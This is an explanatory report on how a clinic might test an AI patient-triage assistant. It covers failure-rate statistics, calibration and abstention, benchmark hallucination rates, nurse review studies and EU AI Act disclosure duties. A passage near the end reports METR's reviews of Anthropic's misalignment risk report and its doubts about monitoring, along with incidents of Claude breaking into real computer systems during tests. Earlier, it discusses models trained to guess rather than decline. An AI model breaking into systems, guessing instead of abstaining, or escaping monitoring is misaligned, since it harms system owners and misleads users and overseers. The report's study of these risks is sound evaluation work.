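A clinic with 20,000 conversations a year would need 15 years without a failure to support a claim that its AI assistant fails less than once in 100,000 conversations. A hundred such clinics together could gather the same evidence in about eight weeks. The count is valid only if the clinics would notice a failure, and their records may never show what happened to a patient who goes to another hospital or dies at home. The count also applies to only one version of the assistant, so if the supplier replaces the model in week seven, the clinics can't simply combine the conversations from before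 and after the change.

Operating experience also comes too late to justify the first day of use, when patients face a risk that nobody has yet measured. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society could set less stringent requirements for some systems early in their use. They wanted people to discuss this openly as a question of acceptable risk instead of overstating the technical evidence.

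### Which uses need such rates

The table gives the number of clean, independent tests behind a 95 percent limit. The first two uses are illustrations.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 emergencies | 299 | Telephone triage, if nurses now miss 2 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 fields | 2,995 | Reading amounts from bank documents |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 | A protection system at the highest safety level of IEC 61508, an industrial standard |
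| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | Critical equipment in an airliner |

Extremely low failure rates are necessary where a failure can kill many people, the system runs constantly or must work the moment something else fails, and nobody has time to step in. Flight control and reactor shutdown are the standard examples. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system of the EPR, a reactor then proposed for Britain, was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands. No feasible test could show that a general-purpose model fails that rarely. An engineer can still use such a model to summarise maintenance reports, while a much simpler system, which experts can analyse as well as test, controls the reactor.

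In most of the uses that hospitals, banks and law firms have in mind, the people who do the work now make mistakes at rates that a test can measure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A law firm whose lawyers read every cited case can accept an AI research assistant with a failure rate that would be intolerable in a cockpit. Rabanser and colleagues likewise want the reliability requirement to rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work, but not as a system that acts alone.

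The patient assistant acts alone whenever it advises rest at home. To test it, the clinic needs several hundred varied emergencies, a grader it has checked for blind spots, and a measured miss rate for its own nurses, but not three billion hours of testing. Many clinics haven't measured their nurses' miss rate, so they can't tell whether a miss rate below 1 percent would be an improvement.

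## Abstention and human review

If tests show that the patient assistant gives wrong advice in 2 percent of conversations, and the clinic thinks this is too many, it has two options besides waiting for a better model. It can let the assistant decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong, or have a nurse check the advice before the patient sees it. Researchers call the first option abstention, which includes passing a case to a person as well as refusing to answer. Both options take up nurses' time. Abstention helps only if the assistant's confidence tends to be lower when its advice is wrong, and review helps only if the nurse catches errors, but an accuracy test doesn't measure either of these.

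### Calibration

To abstain sensibly, a system needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. A developer can get this estimate from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, ask the model to state its confidence, or run the case several times and count how often the answers agree. The last method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant reports 90 percent confidence in 200 conversations, its advice should be right in about 180 of them. The clinic can check this by sorting its test cases into confidence bands and counting the right answers in each.

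Good calibration isn't enough for abstention. An assistant that is right in 92 percent of cases and reports 92 percent confidence for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help identify the 8 percent of cases it gets wrong. Calibration can also hold on average and fail for a group. In the earlier example, the assistant was right for 94 percent of English messages and 84 percent of Spanish ones. If it reports 92 percent confidence for every message, its confidence is 2 percentage points too low for English and 8 points too high for Spanish.

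One remedy is to base confidence on the operating conditions as well as on the model's own output. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) did this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They combined uncertainty about the car's object detector with measurements such as fog, light and speed, so that the safety estimate can fall in fog. They demonstrated the method only on this case. A clinic could try something similar by lowering the assistant's confidence for Spanish or very short messages, if its tests show more errors on them.

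### Which cases to answer

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence required for an answer lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if confidence tends to be higher for correct answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The table gives four points on such a curve for an invented test with 1,000 conversations.

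| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 800 | 14 | 80% | 1.8% |
| 0.70 | 950 | 44 | 95% | 4.6% |
| None | 1,000 | 69 | 100% | 6.9% |

The clinic's choice among these points depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one cost c, and declining earn 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

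p − (1 − p)c

This is more than 0 when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, c is 9 and the assistant should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. In the table, this threshold gives 786 right answers and 14 wrong ones, for a score of 786 − 9 × 14 = 660. Answering everything scores 310, and a threshold of 0.99 scores 480 because the assistant declines many cases it would have got right.

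The rule depends on good calibration. If the assistant reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 85 percent of the time, it loses half a point per answer on average and would do better to decline.

Declining to answer usually has some value, positive or negative. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −c and declining v, the assistant should answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds (c + v)/(1 + c). With c = 9, this threshold is 0.9 when declining is worth 0. When a nurse is free to take over, declining might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.95. At night, when no nurse is on duty and a frightened patient would be left without advice, declining might be worth −2, which lowers the threshold to 0.7. The same assistant should therefore answer more cases at night, although the clinic would do better to arrange an out-of-hours service.

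Treating all errors as equally harmful is also too simple for triage. If an assistant is 95 percent confident in "rest at home", there may still be a 5 percent chance that the patient is having a heart attack. If it is only 60 percent confident in "call an ambulance", passing the case to a nurse could waste minutes that the patient needs. The clinic should set a high confidence threshold for advice to wait and a low one for advice to go to hospital.

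At the 0.9 threshold, the assistant passes 200 of 1,000 patients to nurses. These cases are harder than usual, since the assistant would have been wrong about 55 of them. If the nurses get 10 percent of the 200 wrong, they add 20 errors to the assistant's 14, so the service misadvises 34 patients, compared with 69 if the assistant answered everyone. A clinic that based its estimate on the nurses' error rate for ordinary calls would probably expect too few errors.

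### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's confidence into a list of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. The clinic takes 999 past conversations for which its doctors have agreed on the right level of urgency. It scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right level, so a high score means the assistant gave the right level a low probability. The clinic sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for a 95 percent guarantee, takes the 950th.

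Suppose that score is 0.88. For each new patient, the assistant then lists every level it gives a probability of at least 0.12. If it gives 0.70 to "doctor today", 0.20 to "appointment next week", 0.07 to "ambulance" and 0.03 to "rest at home", the list contains the first two. The assistant could refer a patient to a nurse whenever the list doesn't contain exactly one level.

On average, the list is guaranteed to include the right level for at least 95 percent of patients. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, though the lists then get longer. The guarantee is useful to a downstream developer that cannot inspect the model.

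The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning roughly that the new patient comes from the same pool as the 999 old ones. A flu epidemic, a branch in a different district or a new version of the model can break this assumption, and the formula's output won't show that it has been broken.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to patients overall and may not hold for emergencies. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, the lists could omit "ambulance" for all 20 and still contain the right level for 98 percent of patients. The clinic can avoid this by calibrating on emergencies separately. A 99 percent guarantee for emergencies needs at least 99 past emergencies.

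The guarantee is also an average over all lists, so it may not hold for those with a single level. Suppose the assistant gives a single level to 500 of 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them, while the other 500 lists all contain the right level. The overall figure is 95 percent, which meets the guarantee, but the patients who get advice without a nurse get wrong advice 10 percent of the time. Related methods set the confidence threshold to limit errors among the answered cases directly, but they also need new cases to resemble the old ones.

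### How often leading models guess

General-purpose models differ widely in how often they decline. The firm Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measures this with questions of factual recall in six fields, including health and law. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

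On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the share of questions each model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, out of those it didn't get right. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 got the most questions right, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The benchmark's leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5.2 79 percent right and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12 percent of all questions wrong, which is a rate of roughly 57 percent. So a model can recall more facts than any other and still guess more often than it abstains when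 it doesn't know the answer.

The definition matters because other "hallucination rates" measure something else. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent a few hours later. That month, Artificial Analysis put the same model at 51 percent on an older set of questions. Figures this far apart can be consistent. If a model answers 96 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, it is wrong on 2 percent of all questions but has a hallucination rate of 50 percent by Artificial Analysis' definition.

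A low rate doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable either. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0 percent, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent. So the clinic also needs the share of right answers. The table combines the two for four models, with approximate counts per 1,000 questions calculated from rounded percentages. The last two columns apply the scoring rule above, with c = 1 and c = 9.

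| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 790 | 120 | 90 | 670 | −290 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 580 | 46 | 374 | 534 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 653 | 173 | 174 | 480 | −904 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 480 | 21 | 499 | 459 | 291 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the best of the four models if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about three times the credit for a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon is best when the penalty is between about three and four times the credit, and Gemini 4 Argon, which answers the fewest questions correctly, is best above that. When the penalty is nine times the credit (c = 9), a system that declined every question would score higher than both Claude models.

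The comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models because their instructions didn't mention the nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. Each row is one point on a model's risk-coverage curve, and an instruction to decline when in doubt might move that point. Settings also move it. Carbon's rate is 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort. The clinic can't use this table to estimate how often its assistant will guess, because the questions test recall, while the assistant mostly has to ask about symptoms and judge urgency.

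Training may have taught models to guess. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis blamed tests that reward right answers but don't penalise wrong ones, because a model then gains by attempting every question. All but three models were then more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Models have improved since. On the older questions, OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions in October 2026, so the latest rates aren't strictly comparable with these.

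### The argument for a human reviewer

Abstention can't prevent errors that the assistant makes with confidence, but a nurse who reviews the advice might catch them. In the simplest arrangement, the assistant drafts the advice and the patient sees it only after a nurse has approved it. If the draft is wrong in 2 percent of conversations, 0.6 percent of patients get wrong advice when the nurse catches 70 percent of the errors, and 1.4 percent do when she catches 30 percent.

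This argument assumes that the nurse can see the error, that she judges the case independently of the assistant, that she has enough time, and that she is able to overrule it. It also assumes that she leaves right advice alone. If e is the assistant's error rate, d the share of errors she corrects and f the share of right advice that she changes to wrong, the share of patients who get wrong advice is

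e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If the model gives wrong advice to 2 percent of patients (e) and the nurse corrects 30 percent of those errors (d), her review reduces the share of patients with wrong advice to 1.4 percent. But if she also changes 1 percent of the right advice to wrong advice, the share rises to 2.4 percent, and patients would be better off without her review.

### Whether reviewers see the errors

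*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence on the first assumption. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model (GPT-4, according to the data package by Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2026) and could then revise it. A doctor examined and treated the same patient independently and later graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms.

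The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53 percent would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35 percent would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. The workers followed 34 percent of all suggestions, but they filtered them poorly. The study's counts imply that they followed 37 percent of the suggestions that moved towards the doctor's plan and 34 percent of those that moved away from it.

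The nurses judged some kinds of suggestion much better than others. For advice to patients, they followed 34 percent of the suggestions that agreed with the doctor and 11 percent of those that didn't. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48 and 45 percent. A clinic that measures only an overall catch rate could therefore miss a kind of error that its nurses almost never notice.

The workers also reported errors in only 0.5 percent of visits, although 56 percent of the workers agreed at the end that the model had made some. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which probably discouraged them. Many products have a button for reporting bad answers, but a clinic would make a serious mistake if it took a low number of reports as a sign of safety.

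The doctors' plans are an imperfect standard, and another language model, GPT-5, sorted the suggestions. The laboratory results don't depend on either, and they support the same conclusion. After reading the model's comments, workers added 27 tests for anaemia. Only one (4 percent) was positive, compared with 11 percent in the study's own broad screening. In one case of malaria, the model told the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the medicine. The model's comment was right and the original plan included the test, yet the revision would have left the patient worse off.

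### Whether reviewers judge independently

A reviewer who has already seen the assistant's answer may adopt it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent.

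The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good product's would be, which should have made the readers more suspicious. The experiment also used images and a single fixed suggestion, whereas a language model's written explanation could help a nurse notice an error or persuade her to accept it. Still, performance fell even among highly experienced radiologists, which makes it hard to believe that expertise alone protects a reviewer.

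The clinic could ask nurses to record their own judgement before they see the assistant's. However, the Nigerian workers wrote their own plans first and still hardly distinguished helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones when they revised those plans.

### Time and rare errors

If the clinic has 20,000 conversations a year and a nurse spends three minutes on each, review takes 1,000 hours. At an error rate of 2 percent, she finds something to correct in at most one conversation in 50. If the next version of the model is wrong in only 0.2 percent of conversations, a nurse who reviews 80 a day would see an error about once every six working days, and few people stay alert for that long. If her catch rate fell from 70 to 30 percent, 0.14 percent of patients would get wrong advice. This is better than the previous 0.6 percent, but it is only about a fourfold reduction, even though the model makes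 a tenth as many errors.

With abstention, the clinic can send the nurse only the cases in which the assistant has low confidence or a mistake would do the most harm. She then reads fewer conversations and finds more errors per hour. But nobody checks the remaining cases, where the assistant may be confident and wrong, so the clinic should also send her a random sample of those.

### Overruling a model that is right

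The power to overrule a model matters only if the nurse uses it well. A large trial in Kenya found professionals disregarding a model that was usually right. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which studied a tool at 16 clinics run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, entered their notes as usual. GPT-4o read the notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The officers could accept or ignore its comments.

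An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20 percent of the alerts fully, 57 percent partly and 23 percent not at all. The panel considered the officers' decision justified in only 28 percent of cases.

The panel had not met the patients, and the officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. The Nigerian study is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Academic doctors reviewed the records of 59 of its patients and found an error rate 16 percentage points lower in the assisted plans than in the unassisted ones. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a difference of under 4 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics saw more benefit in the extra treatment the model recommended.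 The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the doctors on site may have known more about the patients. Even with some allowance for this, 72 percent is a lot of unjustified decisions, and a clinic can't assume that professionals who are free to reject advice will choose correctly which advice to reject.

### Where assistance helped

Agweyu and colleagues' trial mainly tested whether the tool helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed (for example, symptoms persisted or the patient needed emergency care) for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 percent of the assisted patients and 9 percent of the rest. After adjustment for clinic and officer,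 the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. In absolute terms, the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

That result rules out a large harm to patients in general and is consistent with a modest benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was optimistic because the officers fully followed only one in five of the tool's red alerts. Other measures improved clearly. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74 percent higher with the tool, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71 percent higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

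The trial provides little evidence about rare, serious harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions with the tool and 17 without it, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment, the group that matters most for the patient assistant.

An earlier study of a nearly identical tool, covering about 40,000 visits at Penda Health, found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. In Nigeria, assistance reduced the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine from 38.3 to 35.8 percent, and the share that lacked needed instructions fell by a similar amount. Tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

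Experiments with written cases have given mixed results too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points more than the unassisted doctors, so the doctors who had it largely failed to use the better answers available to them. A year later, the same researchers tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it.

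All of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are several generations old. A current model would give better suggestions, so a reviewer who accepted all of them would do less harm. But much of this improvement could be lost if professionals ignore good advice, as they did with the Kenyan alerts and in Goh's first experiment.

### Loss of skill

Human review may also weaken over time, because people who rely on a model get less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that points out growths. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its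 introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

A fall of 6 points is large, and the doctors were experienced specialists. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. The AI also marked spots on a screen, which differs from giving written advice. Agweyu and colleagues mention loss of skill only as a possibility that needs more research, and their trial was too short to detect it.

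The clinic would notice the loss when the assistant fails and nurses have to take every call themselves. It can guard against this by having each nurse handle some calls every week without the assistant and comparing her results with those from before the launch.

### Testing the nurse and the assistant together

The clinic can't tell how well the nurse and the assistant will perform together by testing them separately. The share of errors she catches depends on which errors the assistant makes, how often it makes them, how the screen presents the advice and how many conversations she has to read. The Oxford trial found a similar gap between how well models performed on their own and how well patients performed using them.

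Ideally the clinic would run a randomised trial of nurses with and without the assistant. But if nurses alone miss two emergencies in 100, the trial would need about 2,300 emergencies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to one in 100. A single clinic would not see nearly that many, though a network of clinics might.

An easier test is to plant errors, as the clinic did to check its grader. The clinic puts invented patients in the nurse's queue, some with wrong advice and some with right advice. It counts how many errors she corrects, how often she makes right advice wrong and how long she takes. If she corrects 70 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 60 and 79 percent. With an assistant that is wrong 2 percent of the time, between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of patients would get wrong advice because she missed the error. Any right advice she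 made wrong would add to that figure.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because a nurse who finds 20 in one afternoon will know she is being tested. One a day would give the clinic about 250 in a year, including some at times when nurses are tired or busy. Before launch, the clinic could get a first estimate by running the same test for several weeks with a few nurses and past calls. It could then repeat the test whenever the model, the screen or the nurses' workload changes.

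## What the model developer's evidence is worth after adaptation and updates

The company building the patient assistant starts with a model that its developer has already tested, often at far greater expense than the company could afford. If the company could rely on those tests, it could spend its own budget testing the assistant on the emergencies and half-finished messages that only its clinics can supply. How much it can rely on them depends on how much of the evidence it sees, and on whether results for the bare model still hold after the company adds instructions, references and tools, and after the supplier changes the model.

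### What EU law entitles the company to know

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, sets out a model developer's main duty to the companies that build on its model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must give them enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own legal obligations. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

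The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the data used for training and testing. Evaluation results, error rates and known failure modes are not on the list, so a supplier could fill in every item without telling the company how often the model misreads a message.

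Article 53(1)(a) requires the developer to record its evaluation results, but the developer has to provide that record only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. The company's best argument for seeing the results is the general standard in Article 53(1)(b), since it can hardly understand a model's limitations without them. The Act doesn't make clear which results, if any, that standard entitles the company to see. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models. The company can at least run an open-source model on its own computers and test it as much as it likes.

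Model developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's Model Documentation Form is intended to work as a model card, a document that describes a model to its users, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The form marks which entries go to downstream developers and which go only to authorities. Developers that sign the code also promise to answer further necessary questions, normally within 14 days, so the company may learn more by asking a precise question than by requesting "all safety information".

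Article 25(2), as amended in July 2026, is much more specific. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it requires the original provider of an AI system to give a new provider technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted technical access for testing and validation. This is close to what the company needs, but Article 25(2) doesn't cover the company, because the duty arises when somebody becomes the new provider of a finished system, and the company built its own system on a model.

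The paragraph probably doesn't help the hospital that turned an office assistant into a triage tool either. The duty disappears if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and the office assistant's supplier had excluded medical use. The hospital would then have all of a provider's duties and no right to the supplier's records of failures. This is fair to a supplier that never wanted medical customers, but it withholds the information from a hospital that is using the product far outside the job its supplier had in mind. (The exception doesn't fit a firm that rebrands a triage product, because that system was high-risk already.)

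Article 25(4) gives the company its own claim on its supplier. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This covers general-purpose models even if they are open-source, and there is no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. But the two sides must negotiate the details, and a small company that rents a model on standard terms has little bargaining power. Both paragraphs of Article 25 belong to the postponed high-risk rules, so until December 2027 at the earliest the company mostly gets what Article 53 and its contract give it.

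### What to ask the supplier for

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) proposes a list of information that suppliers might share so that a high-risk system can meet the Act's accuracy and robustness requirements. The questions in the second column apply his list to the patient assistant.

| Information on Schnurr's list | What the company might ask |
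|---|---|
| Average performance on the relevant measures | How often does the model break a written rule, such as "never name a diagnosis"? |
| How performance varies with inputs, time and setting | How much worse is the model in Spanish than in English? |
| Events that can make performance deteriorate | After how many messages does it lose track of early answers? |
| How the supplier tested, and how widely | Who graded the answers, and with which settings? |
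| Possible errors, faults and inconsistencies | What failures have other medical customers reported? |
| Vulnerabilities and safeguards | Can text in a reference document override the company's instructions? |
| Updates and patches | What has changed, and when will the old version disappear? |

Schnurr presents the list as a first proposal and notes that, in principle, a company can test the finished system without any of this information. The supplier's answers are most useful for deciding what to test. If the supplier reports that the model loses track after 40 messages, the company can make that problem a low priority, because its assistant asks at most ten questions. If the supplier reports trouble with negations in Spanish, the company should write more test cases with phrases like "no me duele el pecho".

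A supplier with thousands of customers can't answer every request, so Schnurr would let it decline those that have no connection to a specific legal obligation. He would also entitle a customer to more information the more the supplied part influences the system's risks. By that measure the company has a strong claim to information, since the model shapes nearly all of the assistant's advice. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check and vouch for evidence too sensitive to hand over, such as details of unrepaired vulnerabilities.

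If the company rents the model through a cloud provider, it may have no contract with the model developer. Schnurr wants each firm to pass information along the chain of existing contracts, but Article 25(4) barely covers contracts further up the chain. He also proposes exempting suppliers from Article 25(4) if they clearly rule out high-risk use, unless they have accepted such use in practice. The Act has no such exemption. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series. The views are Schnurr's own, but any firm that supplies models would benefit from this exemption.

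### What developers publish

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models that anyone can download and run. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields about safety. The safety sections often gave only a general warning, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing how the model was tested, which failures occurred or what made the safeguards fail. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was, so the company can't assume that a widely used model has a good card.

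Chae and colleagues measured coverage by counting keywords, which probably overstates it, because a card that mentions bias once in a disclaimer counts as covering bias. They didn't study the closed models that companies rent. Developers of those models usually publish a longer report, called a system card, when they release a new one. A system card can contain dozens of test results, but they describe one version of the model, on the tests and with the settings that its developer chose. For example, the company couldn't tell from a high rate of refusals to dangerous requests how often the model refuses to discuss a patient's bleeding.

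Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but a model with complete documentation can still be bad at triage.

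Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others could cleanly verify or refute, and that talk of outside "auditing" is premature until they do. More disclosure would not by itself solve this problem. Cotra writes mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale for the patient assistant. The company can check a claim that the model lists every medicine in 998 of 1,000 notes, but not a claim that it "performs strongly in health".

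### When an outsider checks the developer

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined one developer's safety argument more closely than almost any customer could. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that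 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A downstream developer that read only the conclusion, "low risk", would miss how soon it could become outdated, which depends on why the risk is low. Safeguards that work may carry over to the next model, but an argument that the model isn't capable enough to pose a higher risk gets weaker with every improvement in capability.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. It did redact a separate METR study published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had far more access to internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,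 saying this evidence could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

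A developer can also overlook facts about its own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission only while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic reported these mistakes itself, and a developer that reports none may have searched less thoroughly.

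Reports of this kind cover catastrophes such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, so even a flawless one would not answer the company's question about triage.

### Use restrictions as evidence

If a supplier's terms forbid medical triage, the company should ask why, because the ban is evidence about the model only if the supplier imposed it after seeing the model fail with patients. The supplier's lawyers may have wanted to avoid lawsuits. A supplier of finished systems may also have added the ban because, under Article 25(2), a clear exclusion frees it from handing over its failure records.

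In 2026 Anthropic gave a technical reason for one of its restrictions, saying that frontier models, the most capable ones available, were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. A supplier usually gains by making its product sound more capable, so an admission that could reduce sales deserves more weight than a promotional claim. But this is a general judgement about one extreme use, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how often the model would misjudge a heart attack.

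The absence of a restriction is weaker evidence. Only 106 of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied had an acceptable use policy. Alibaba publishes one for its Qwen models, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Chae and colleagues also argue that common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant such broad rights that a separate use policy may have no legal force. A company that finds nothing about medicine in a model's card therefore can't infer that the developer considered medical use and saw no problem.

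### Whether test results carry over to the finished system

A respectable argument for reusing the developer's results is that the assistant contains the same model the developer tested. Its weights, the numbers set in training, are identical, so it still has the same knowledge and tendencies. The company's instructions and filters only narrow what the model may do, so by this argument the finished system should be at least as good and as safe as the model on its own.

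The claim about knowledge is mostly right. A model trained before a drug came on the market will still lack information about it after the company writes a page of instructions, though it can look the drug up if the company supplies a reference. The claim about habits is much weaker, because a model's behaviour depends on the text it is given, which includes everything the company adds. These additions don't always narrow the model's behaviour.

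**Fine-tuning** breaks the argument at its first step, because further training changes the model's weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests even when the new training data contained nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure produced surprisingly different safety results. So if the company fine-tunes the model on past nurse calls, it has to test the copy it will use rather than rely on a result for last month's copy.

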